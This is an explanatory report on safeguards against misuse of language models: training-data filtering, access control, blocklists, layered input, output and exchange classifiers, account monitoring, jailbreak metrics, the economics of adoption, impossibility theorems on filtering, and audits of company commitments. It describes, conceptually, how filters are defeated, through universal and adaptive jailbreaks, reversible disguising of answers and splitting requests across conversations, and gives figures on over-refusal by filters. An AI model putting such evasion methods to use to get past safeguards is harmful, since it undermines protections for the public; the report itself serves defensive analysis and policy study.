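# Safeguards for language models: why proposed restrictions are adopted slowly, and how well deployed safety filters hold

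## The proposed safeguards and how deployed filters work

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes new text in response to what a user types. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft sell access to these models. A model that can draft a letter or correct computer code can also help someone write a fraudulent email or malware, and developers now worry that it could help with a chemical or biological weapon. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep people from using a model to cause harm. Most of the safeguards that researchers, companies and governments have proposed fall into three families. Capability restriction makes the model unable to do the harmful thing, access control limits who may use the model, and blocklists list the words, topics, users or regions that a service will refuse.

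In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) compare these options. They define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They acknowledge that every restriction has drawbacks. A measure that stops a few criminals may also stop many ordinary users, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They consider a restriction on capabilities worthwhile when other measures are not enough, the possible harm is high and the restriction can narrowly target the harmful use.

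### Three families of proposal

Capability restriction usually starts with the training data. If a developer removes a kind of material before training, the model has much less chance to learn it. Early examples came from image generators. Anderljung and Hazell note that OpenAI filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the data for DALL-E 2, and that the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did something similar. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied the idea to text and to hazardous biology. It compared models trained on unfiltered data with models trained on data filtered at varying levels of strictness, using one test of knowledge close to biological weapons work and other tests of general knowledge. A filter strict enough to remove the dangerous material may also remove useful science, and the paper found some sign of this when it compared filter designs. Filtering in several stages generally did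 less damage to general knowledge than filtering in one stage, but removed slightly less of the hazardous biology.

Access control leaves the model as capable as it was. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts; anyone who has them can run the model.) OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but declined to release the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It released a much smaller version instead. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure it was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. In May it called this policy staged release, in which a developer publishes a family of models gradually, from small to large, and uses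 the time between stages to look for bad effects.

OpenAI released the model in stages over nine months, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The company published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and finally the full version with 1.5 billion. Meanwhile, it gave four research partners access to the larger versions. Cornell University, for instance, studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model.

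It is hard to say whether the delay achieved anything. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported within a day of the announcement that academic specialists in language processing had reacted mostly with hostility, and that some of them thought OpenAI was after publicity. Solaiman and colleagues, most of them OpenAI staff, later found people on public forums discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no significant steps towards it. They cautioned that this kind of monitoring would miss a state or a well-organised criminal group. Their finding is equally consistent with the delay having worked and with the model never having been very dangerous. OpenAI also could not have waited indefinitely. One group of students published a similar model before the nine months were up, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated people could replicate the rest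 whatever OpenAI did.

Staged release is also designed to end with the weights being public. Toby Shevlane proposed a more lasting arrangement in *Structured access* (2022). The developer never hands out copies of the model, and people use it remotely, typically through an API, an interface that sends a customer's text to the developer's computers and returns the answer. The developer must restrict what people can do with the system and prevent them from removing those restrictions by altering the system or taking it apart. GPT-2's staged release met neither requirement once a given size of the model had been released.

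Developers who keep a model's weights on their own servers can also choose their customers. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers borrow "Know Your Customer" checks from banking and compare new users with lists of known scammers, potential terrorists or organisations under American trade restrictions. These controls depend on the weights staying private, and weights can leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, as the first stage of a gradual release, and that the weights leaked twelve days later.

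Blocklists, called blacklists in older texts, are the crudest of the three and probably the easiest to build. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, came with a list of 1,170 words that it would not accept from users or produce itself. The list was scrambled, but Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University and his colleagues studied it, and NYU's *Banned* reports that it included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist" and "liberal" as well as offensive terms. Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were meant more to spare the company embarrassment than to protect anyone.

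In a later case, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever a conversation called for the name "David Mayer" or one of a few others, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. A hard-coded filter on the model's output caused the error. Willison (2024) pointed out that many of the names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them, and that the same request worked through OpenAI's API. The block was therefore in the consumer app, and the model itself could write the names.

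A blocklist blocks a slur even when a news report is quoting it. Its one real use is to catch specific terms that more sophisticated software misses. A Microsoft customer reported in a forum post, *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, that the standard filter did not recognise a Cantonese expression for self-harm. A blocklist with a single entry immediately stopped the expression in users' messages.

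### One request through a commercial service

Commercial services combine these measures with others that judge each request on its content. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer with the layers of safeguards they expect leading companies to use. Suppose a customer of such a company asks for help with something dangerous.

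Customers must pass an identity check to open an account before they can send any text. The check doesn't screen what they ask. Its main value in Clymer and colleagues' design is to make it difficult for someone who has lost an account to open another without attracting suspicion.

The request then goes to the input filter. A safety filter is a program separate from the model, usually a classifier, which is software that sorts text into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless". Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, call such a program a guardrail and give Llama Guard as an example. Meta made Llama Guard by further training one of its own small language models to sort conversations into categories that the operator has written down. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the classifiers that check both prompts and answers when businesses use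 OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. An input filter checks only the prompt, and if it classifies the prompt as harmful, the model never receives it.

If the prompt passes, it reaches the model, which the developer has trained to decline certain requests. In Clymer and colleagues' example, this refusal training teaches the model to follow a written set of principles. The model receives the whole conversation and can interpret it better than a small classifier would. But refusal is a learned behavior that the right wording can sometimes get around, so developers place separate programs before and after the model.

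The answer then goes through an output filter, and designs differ in what this filter reads. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) paired an input classifier with an output classifier that read only the answer. The output classifier ran as the model wrote, so it could stop a harmful answer partway. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that an answer can look harmless alone but be harmful when read with the question that prompted it. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation so far.

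That takes more computing, about 50% more in their first version. To reduce this, they put a smaller classifier in front, which reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. In one version, about a tenth of the traffic reached the larger classifier. Since a false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, the developer can set that stage to flag exchanges very readily. In the final version, the first stage is a small calculation on the signals that the main model already produces internally as it writes.

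The safeguards described so far judge a single conversation. Misuse may be noticeable only in an account's full history if someone spreads a project over weeks or makes fifty failed attempts. In Microsoft's abuse monitoring system, authorised employees may review content that classifiers have flagged or that looks like part of an abusive pattern, and they confirm or correct the software's judgement. Past a certain threshold, the company notifies the customer and acts. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account, and in serious cases reports the person to the authorities. It also collects jailbreaks that its output classifiers catch or that people report, and retrains the model and the filters on them every 24 hours.

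The full pipeline is the model plus every filter and check that a request passes through, and it can differ between customers of the same model. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* says that customers with special approval can turn off the content filters for OpenAI's models. Customers can also be exempted from human review. A test of "the model" may therefore be a test of the bare model, the API with standard filters, or a consumer app with extra filters, and a result for one may not hold for the others.

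Publishing a model's weights removes most of the pipeline. Anderljung and Hazell mention that users could disable the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

| Layer | What it works from | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of training data | Nothing at the time of use; it acts before training | Stays, unless someone teaches the model the missing material |
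| Identity check | Who the user is | Gone |
| Input filter | The prompt | Optional for whoever runs the model |
| Refusal training | The whole conversation | Stays at first, but further training can weaken or remove it |
| Output filter | The answer, alone or with the conversation | Optional for whoever runs the model |
| Monitoring and suspension | An account's requests over time | Gone; the developer has no record and no account to close |

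Businesses that build products on an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) can put filters back, and many have good reason to, but they have to do the work themselves. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that most closed models come with some filtering built in, while developers who use open models must choose from a young market of tools that often do not work together. People who want to do harm will not install filters, which explains the interest in removing training data, the only measure in the table that might still work after the weights are published.

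### How to measure a failure

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model or its filters allow what they are supposed to refuse. Some jailbreaks work on one question but not another. A universal jailbreak can be reused across questions, which makes it much more important, because a dangerous project usually needs many answers. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the test questions in a domain. Clymer and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a procedure that is automatic, or trivially easy for a person to carry out, and that turns any question into an input that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give. A system could easily have a universal jailbreak under the looser definition but none under the stricter one.

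The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that obtain the forbidden output. It also depends on what counts as success, since an answer may be vague, wrong or incomplete. Cunningham and colleagues score each answer against a list of criteria and treat it as harmful if it meets at least half as many of them as an answer from the same kind of model without safeguards. The same attacks would have a lower success rate if the threshold were higher.

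Filters also block some harmless requests and answers, which are called false positives. Classifiers give a score, and the developer picks the score at which to block, so a developer can always catch more attacks by accepting more false positives. A success rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate. For one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set their filters to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges, before letting anyone attack the filters.

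Anthropic's earlier system refused 0.38% of requests in live traffic. The newer one flagged 0.05% in a trial where it ran alongside the live service without affecting it. Some of those requests presumably should have been blocked, so these figures are upper limits on the share of all traffic that the filters stop by mistake. The laboratory tests measure how many attacks the filters catch at such settings.

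### Why a low success rate may not protect against a persistent user

A success rate of 1% sounds reassuring, and for a user who tries once it is. But a blocked user can usually try again. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p and that the tries are independent, so that the result of one has no influence on the next. A single try fails with probability 1 - p, and k tries all fail with probability (1 - p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

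1 - (1 - p)^k.

With p at 1% and k at 100, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. It passes 50% on the 69th try. If the developer cuts p to 0.1%, the chance falls to about 9.5% over 100 tries but is back at 63% over 1,000. To keep it below 5% over 100 tries, the developer would need to cut p to about 0.05%.

Real tries are not independent, so the formula can give a chance of success that is too high or too low. Suppose a tester sends 100 different harmful requests once each, and one gets through. Each request might have a 1% chance every time it is sent, or one request might always get through and the other 99 never. The attack success rate is 1% in both cases. But a user who asks one particular question 100 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer in the first case. In the second, repetition doesn't help, and the user has only the 1% chance of having picked the question that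 always gets through. To tell the two cases apart, a tester has to send the same request many times.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the input according to how the safeguard reacted, so p, the chance that a given try succeeds, may rise from one try to the next. Once somebody finds a universal jailbreak, p rises to nearly 1 for most questions in that domain, for everyone who has a copy. Account suspensions and filter retraining make attacks harder. A user suspended after a dozen suspicious requests can't make 100 tries without first regaining access, and a jailbreak that works one day may be in the filter's training data the next.

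For these reasons Clymer and colleagues prefer to measure effort. In their scheme a red team, people whom the developer pays to defeat its safeguards, works through a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many each member has fulfilled against the hours spent. When a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them so and adds hours to their total, because an actual ban would waste their time. A separate team determines how many hours to add by measuring how long a banned user takes to get back in.

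## Arguments about cost, competition and the limits of filtering

Developers adopt a safeguard only if it works, they can build it, they have a reason to, and they expect it to prevent more harm than it causes. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) sets out four criteria that cover these conditions. They were written for propaganda campaigns that use machine-written text, but they apply to other misuse as well. Technical feasibility is whether anyone can build the measure, leaving politics aside. Social feasibility is whether the people who would carry it out can act alone, have an incentive to act, and are allowed to under existing law. Downside risk is the harm the measure itself could do, such as censorship or favouring some languages over others. Impact is how far the measure would reduce the threat if carried out.

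Feasible measures often have little impact. Removing all machine-written text from the internet would end the threat, but nobody can do it. Warning the public about such text is easy but achieves much less. Goldstein and colleagues observe that the most reliable measure is not to build large language models, but that this is extremely unlikely.

One proposed restriction on model capabilities is a law limiting what text developers may collect for training. A government could penalise collection without any new technology, though it would struggle to keep people away from text already on the public internet. A strict law would need a lot of political will, and it would hurt legitimate businesses and perhaps the researchers who build tools to detect propaganda. It would also achieve little unless it bound every developer. A company can filter its own training data without anyone else's agreement,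 but the benefit is limited to its own models.

Some companies already use stricter access controls to limit who can use their hosted models. OpenAI at first asked applicants how they planned to use its models, then replaced this with a faster automated sign-up. Goldstein and colleagues see the difficulty as social, because the measure works only if many companies adopt it and each has an incentive not to. The downside is that a few providers gain power over who benefits from the technology. The impact of these controls depends on whether anyone has published a comparable model.

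They mention restrictions on what users may type, such as the image generator DALL-E 2's screening of violent, adult or political requests, but do not score them separately. Such a blocklist would score very high on feasibility. One company can write it in an afternoon without consulting anybody, although keeping it current as new controversies arise takes more effort. ChatGPT's trouble with the name David Mayer illustrates the downside. The impact is small because users can usually rephrase their requests.

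### Rare harm and false alarms

Almost everyone who uses a language model wants nothing dangerous, which makes even accurate filtering expensive. In an example with invented numbers, a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That gives 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. If employees spent five minutes reviewing each flag, the company would need more than 100 people working eight-hour days to find those 95 requests.

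This is mostly because harmful requests are rare. If 10,000 of the 10 million requests were harmful, about half the requests flagged by the same filter would be harmful. A filter for weapons questions will therefore have a higher proportion of false alarms than an equally accurate filter for insults, which are more common.

The general rule needs two quantities. Let Ω be the odds that a request is harmful before anyone checks it, here about 1 to 100,000. Let Λ, the likelihood ratio, be the share of harmful requests that the filter flags divided by the share of harmless ones that it flags, here 0.95/0.001 = 950. The share of flags that are right is

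ΩΛ / (1 + ΩΛ),

or 0.94% in this case. Rather than make the filter less sensitive and miss more harmful requests, the company can usually do better with a second check on the flagged ones. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on language models that test computer systems for weaknesses, shows that the likelihood ratios of the two checks multiply if the checks make their mistakes independently. Suppose the second check keeps 95% of the harmful requests that reach it and only 1% of the harmless ones. About 90 harmful and 100 harmless requests remain, so 47% of the flags are now right, and two reviewers could get through them in a day. The cost is about five more harmful requests missed.

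It is hard to make two checks independent, though. If the second check repeats the first one's mistake on a tenth of the false alarms, nearly 1,100 of them remain, and the share of correct flags falls from 47% to under 8%. If it repeats every mistake, the company gains nothing from adding it. *Agentic Security* warns that two checks tend to fail on the same inputs when they are versions of one model with different prompts.

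It therefore helps to build the two checks differently. Cunningham and colleagues compared separate classifiers with their first-stage check, a probe that reads the main model's internal signals. On attack attempts, the classifiers' scores agreed more with each other than with the probe's. The probe and a small classifier together also let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

In the trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of live traffic to the second check, and their final system flagged 0.05%. On the imaginary service, those rates would mean 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals a day. If only 100 of the day's requests were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would still be mistakes. The real share is unknown because nobody knows how many harmful requests Anthropic's traffic contains.

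The second check also accounts for only part of the fall from the earlier system's 0.38% refusal rate. Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* paper measured that rate on 5,000 conversations, so it reflects about 19 refusals. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design for comparison, and it refused 0.073% of live requests.

Two-stage checking has made a bigger difference to computing costs. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that checking every exchange with a model as capable as the one it monitors could double the cost of the service. Their team at Google DeepMind used a probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. Anthropic's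 earlier filters added about 23% to computing costs. Its *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the figure for the new system at about 1%. Filters still refuse some customers, but computing cost, a fair objection to Anthropic's first system, is now a weak one, at least for a company with the staff to build something similar.

### Requests with two possible purposes

False alarms are harder to reduce in some fields because harmful requests look like harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues point out that requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble the common and valuable requests of people who defend computer systems. A better classifier can't fully solve the problem of these "dual-use" requests, because the text may not contain the information needed to tell them apart.

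Anthropic described a biological version of the problem in September 2026. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the company reviewed 30 days of activity on its Claude models and found about 35 research efforts that concerned it. It could not be certain whether the people behind them intended harm. The people in its detailed case studies were working scientists, and one had asked for help with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus. Such research can have a legitimate medical purpose.

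The best answer to the dual-use argument is that a company can consider more than the text a user sends. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic closed the accounts because the users combined sensitive research with attempts to hide where they were and what the work was for. Anthropic could act on that combination without settling what they intended. A company can also restrict an account instead of banning it, which does less harm to an innocent scientist. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic limited some suspicious accounts to older, less capable models.

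Concealment is imperfect evidence too. A scientist in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude has an ordinary reason to hide their location, while a careful wrongdoer at a respectable laboratory may need to hide only their purpose. François and colleagues add that a user's intent may change over time and suggest also considering the user's ability.

A developer can also close a whole subject to the public and open it to people it has vetted, much as OpenAI once gave selected research partners the larger versions of GPT-2. Anthropic has partly closed off biological research in its recent models. Scripps News quotes the company as saying that their safeguards "restrict access to a wide range of dual-use biological research queries". Leong makes the stronger claim that these models reject such queries entirely. Vetting lets a developer be strict with people it doesn't know without refusing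 every biologist, but it burdens honest researchers who haven't yet been vetted.

### Who pays for a safeguard

A developer pays the full cost of a safeguard but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a filter costs $5 million a year in computing, staff and lost customers, and prevents $50 million of harm. Only $2 million of that harm would have fallen on the developer, through lawsuits and bad publicity. Society as a whole gains $45 million from the filter, while the developer loses $3 million. Economists call the harm that falls on other people an externality, and would expect a company in this position to underinvest in safeguards. Goldstein and colleagues think that organisations hoping to sell their models have strong incentives to avoid burdensome checks on customers.

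Companies install filters even when no law requires them to, so the developer's share of the harm cannot always be negligible. François and colleagues think that reputational risk is often a key motive where regulation is absent or unsettled. Developers also have more reason to install safeguards that are cheaper. If the imaginary filter cost $1 million instead of $5 million, the developer would install it out of self-interest. François and colleagues note that incompatible tools increase the cost of safety work, particularly for developers who use open models, and argue that making safeguards easier to implement can be as effective as regulation.

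But a company's concern for its reputation protects the public only from harm that people can trace to the company. If someone used a well-known chatbot to make a weapon, newspapers would probably name the chatbot, but nobody knows which model improved the wording of a fraudulent email. Concern for reputation can also lead a company to protect mainly itself, as Dolan-Gavitt suspected GitHub had done with some entries on Copilot's blocklist. Where the harm is hard to trace, the better remedy is a legal duty that makes the developer bear more of the cost. Goldstein and colleagues leave open whether governments should impose one, but they expressly decline to leave the problem to voluntary action.

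### Users who can go elsewhere

Honest customers who are tired of refusals can switch to a competitor, so each company has a reason to filter a little less than its rivals, even if all of them would prefer that everyone filtered more. Goldstein and colleagues call this a classic collective action problem. They propose a common standard, set by the industry or by government, to remove the advantage of being lax. By 2022, the developers Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 had started to draw up shared norms, but Goldstein and colleagues thought it too early to say how widely others would adopt them or how long they would last.

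Criminals can leave as well, for a weaker model that refuses less or an open-weight model that they run themselves. How much a safeguard achieves then depends on what they lose by moving. Let a be the hours that a harmful project takes with the strong model if nothing stands in the way, s the extra hours needed to get past its safeguards, and b the hours that the project takes with the best unrestricted alternative. A sensible criminal takes the shorter route, so the project takes

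min(a + s, b)

hours. The safeguard can add at most b - a hours, however good it is.

In an invented example, the project takes 200 hours with the strong model and 500 with the alternative. A safeguard that takes 100 hours to defeat adds 100 hours. One that takes 1,000 hours to defeat adds only 300, because the criminal will switch to the alternative. If somebody then publishes an open-weight model that can do the job in 250 hours, either safeguard adds only 50.

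Open-weight models limit what any safeguard on a hosted model can achieve, as critics say, but the safeguard is still useful as long as the hosted model is substantially better. Goldstein and colleagues argue that controls on the best models can still deny propagandists some of the cost savings. And 50 hours is enough to make some people give up. Clymer and colleagues include this in their risk estimate by asking experts how much time would-be offenders are willing to spend. The offender in their example is a novice with less than $30,000, and they count only attempts that last more than two weeks. They compare the risk with the safeguarded assistant on the market to the risk without it, so that a company gets neither credit nor blame for help that people could get anyway.

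François and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models performed nearly on par with the leading closed ones and were good enough for most purposes. If so, the argument from competition is strong for fraud and propaganda, which need only competent prose. It is weaker for difficult scientific work, where a small difference in ability may decide whether a project succeeds.

Supporters of open-weight models also argue that publication makes AI safer. Outsiders can study the internals of a published model, and a supplier can't unexpectedly change a copy that a business runs itself. François and colleagues cite the American cybersecurity agency CISA on a similar dispute about security tools. CISA reports a general consensus that openness helps defenders more than attackers, who often get hold of the tools anyway.

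This argument is a good one for software, where defenders who learn of a flaw can usually fix it. It is weaker for biology, because nobody can quickly make people resistant to a new disease. A developer that accepts the general case for openness can still leave the most hazardous material out of the training data.

### The price of identity checks

According to Tom's Guide, one of the researchers in Anthropic's biology cases used an automatically generated account. An identity check makes such accounts harder to use, but people who have done nothing wrong must also complete it.

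A company that knows its users' names can link each name to everything that person has asked, including questions about illness, debt or politics. Thieves could steal those records, and a government could demand them. A dissident or a journalist protecting a source may reasonably decide not to use the service, and a person without identity documents may be unable to use it.

False alarms make this more serious. If a filter wrongly flags 10,000 requests a day on an anonymous service, it inconveniences users, but with identity checks each false alarm puts a suspicious entry beside a real name. Anthropic evidently saw some danger in such exposure. Leong reports that the company withheld the names of the scientists and institutions in its biology cases because publicity might damage legitimate research, although it shared its findings with government authorities.

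Safety research may also suffer. Outside testers have to send the kinds of requests that get accounts closed, and a researcher who loses an account under their own name cannot easily return. If a company admits only trusted institutions, as Goldstein and colleagues suggest it might, it may exclude independent researchers altogether.

A company can reduce these burdens by asking for identification only where the danger justifies it. For example, it could require identification for unrestricted help with virology but not for help with a cover letter. Approved testers could have accounts exempt from the usual penalties. An outside service could also check identities, and Clymer and colleagues give the example of login.gov, the United States government's sign-in service. In principle, such a service could confirm that an applicant is a real person with no earlier ban without handing over any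 documents. Their hypothetical developer also has a human review the record before it reports a user to the authorities. These measures reduce the loss of privacy but do not eliminate it, because some organisation still has to know who the user is.

### What the theorems on filtering prove

Some theorists argue that filtering cannot fully succeed, however much a company spends. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation. Under this theorem, no general procedure can always decide whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. No filter can therefore correctly classify every possible program as malicious or harmless.

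The theorem assumes idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real ones. But they say antivirus developers have found the problem hard in practice too. Even for idealised computers, the theorem rules out only a perfect filter, not one that is wrong about one program in a million.

Their second result applies to answers of limited length. They assume that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible way a user asks for, that the user may know how to reverse the rewriting, and that the filter has no access to the method. They also assume that a forbidden answer remains forbidden after rewriting. Under those conditions, a filter that judges answers by their meaning has to allow everything or block everything.

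Real models meet the first assumption only partly. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two attacks that disguise text. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other, so the attacker loses much of the help they wanted. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less, and a more capable model might also lose less accuracy.

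The second result also applies only to filters that check answers. A filter that reads the whole conversation may see the user's instructions for disguising the answer. Glukhov and colleagues respond that judging what those instructions will do is again a problem of predicting a program's behaviour.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a weakness that users can exploit without disguising their requests. A user can ask for harmless parts in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. No filter that sees one conversation at a time can reliably stop this, although the user must know, or find out, how the parts fit. Glukhov and colleagues conclude from these results that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and rely on access controls and user monitoring rather than on filters alone, as other fields do when they cannot eliminate a risk.

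Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used cryptography to prove a different limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompts apart. The theorem assumes that there are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but cannot be solved without a set amount of computing time, and that the filter cannot fully inspect the model's internals when it is in use.

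Ball and colleagues proved the result only for a model they designed for the purpose, whose behaviour they admit may be contrived, and not for any commercial model. They extended it to much slower and more powerful filters, but only for a model that actively cooperates with malicious users. They point out that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real ones. In 2016 a thief stole over $60 million from users of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum through a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity.

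Another theorem by Ball and colleagues concerns filters on answers, including filters with more computing power than the model. It applies where harm is difficult to recognise, as in a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of clients to cut costs. They acknowledge that output filters would be trivial to build if harm were easy to recognise. A chemist can recognise instructions for a known poison, so the theorem is less of a problem for filters on chemical weapons than for filters on unfair business advice.

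They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The probes that Anthropic and Google have developed read the model's internal signals, so the theorem about prompts does not cover them. But Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite other work arguing that doing so may be impossible.

Clymer and colleagues measure how long a person would need to find an input that gets past a filter, which a proof that such an input exists does not show. By their standard, a safeguard can be adequate even though people sometimes defeat it, if defeating it generally takes them longer than the time the model's help would save.

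## Audits of what developers have promised and adopted

Outsiders can rarely inspect a developer's filters or account records, so studies of adoption rely mostly on companies' published safety policies, product manuals, blog posts and model cards (the fact sheets that accompany new models). Researchers list safety measures, look for evidence of each and count what they find. This method is inexpensive, anyone can repeat it, and a company can dispute its score by pointing to a document. But a company's safeguards may be better or worse than its description of them.

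### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming their models, protecting model weights from theft and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how far the 16 companies could show that they had kept these commitments.

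The commitments run to only three pages and are often vague, so Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to protect weights, for instance, became three: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

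The average score was 54% (53.3% in the detailed results). OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Companies that signed in the first round also scored higher than later signatories, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what those companies already did. If so, a high score doesn't show that the promise to the White House changed what a company did.

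Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16. This matters a good deal for misuse because a leak of the weights would undo most of the other safeguards. The results section gives the average as 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google, the only others above zero, can have met only one each, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48.

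A company can score zero for reasons other than weak security. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own, so the commitment may not suit them. Others may protect their weights well but keep quiet about it, since a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so companies can disclose something. The 17% figure is good evidence that companies publish little about how they protect weights, but much weaker evidence that the weights are easy to steal.

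Full marks can also be misleading. Fourteen companies scored 100% on the commitment to label machine-made sound and images, but eight of them got full marks because they make no models that produce either. Meta earned its point for protecting children by partnering with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there. The scorers credited any constructive step, even if a company's other conduct contradicted it.

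Scores on the individual indicators mostly fit the argument that companies adopt what is cheap or helps sales. All 16 companies described what their models can do, and all but Apple published a list of uses they forbid. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed their models for every kind of risk named in the commitments. Half the companies earned no points for rewarding people who report flaws, even though this is a cheap way to learn about jailbreaks. But none of the 30 indicators covers filters on requests or answers, so a company could score 100% without running one.

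### The controls in vendors' manuals

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) deals directly with filters. It catalogues 20 "inference-time" controls, which act when a trained model is answering requests. It draws on the product documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI as of 22 May 2026, plus a lighter survey of Amazon's Bedrock. Vertex AI and Bedrock are cloud services through which businesses rent models. Some of the controls record what a system does, some show that the records are trustworthy, and the rest restrict the system or its users.

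Ansari rates a control "currently deployable" if a major provider already runs the underlying technology as a commercial product. Fifteen of the 20 controls meet this criterion.

| Rating | Controls |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable (15) | Include output filters, access control, account identity with request logs, rate limits, regional restrictions, account suspension, limits on what AI agents may do, and reports of capability tests |
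| Near-term, about 2 to 3 years (2) | Logs of which parts of a model each request activates; proof that a model ran inside protected hardware |
| Requires research, about 5 to 10 years (2) | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer; a hardware-backed certificate for each answer |
| Speculative (1) | Records of the energy each request uses |

Vendors have controls that let them manage their own customers, but most of the controls they lack would help outsiders verify their claims. A second rater independently scored seven of the controls, agreeing with the first rater on five and scoring the other two one step more cautiously. This is reasonable agreement, but the sample is small.

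All four vendors offer filters, but the catalogue's single entry for them covers four different products. Amazon sells a filter that customers pay for and configure. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers and may slow, suspend or close an account. OpenAI offers a free classifier that a customer's software can call before or after calling the model, and the classifier checks only what the customer sends it. Google lets customers choose among five thresholds for each of four categories (hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content), but customers can't adjust its filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information.

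The manuals also disclose limits on the controls. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but some customers can get approval to exclude their content. Misuse spread over months would presumably be harder to notice under those terms. OpenAI's customers reach higher usage tiers by spending more, from $5 for the first paid tier to $1,000 for the highest, so the tiers reflect payment more than vetting. Ansari describes the vendors' identity checks as confirming who holds an account, which is less than banks' full "Know Your Customer" checks. Google requires customers to accept additional terms for a few powerful models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Where AI agents run code or operate other software, three of the four vendors leave the customer to build the isolated environment that limits the damage.

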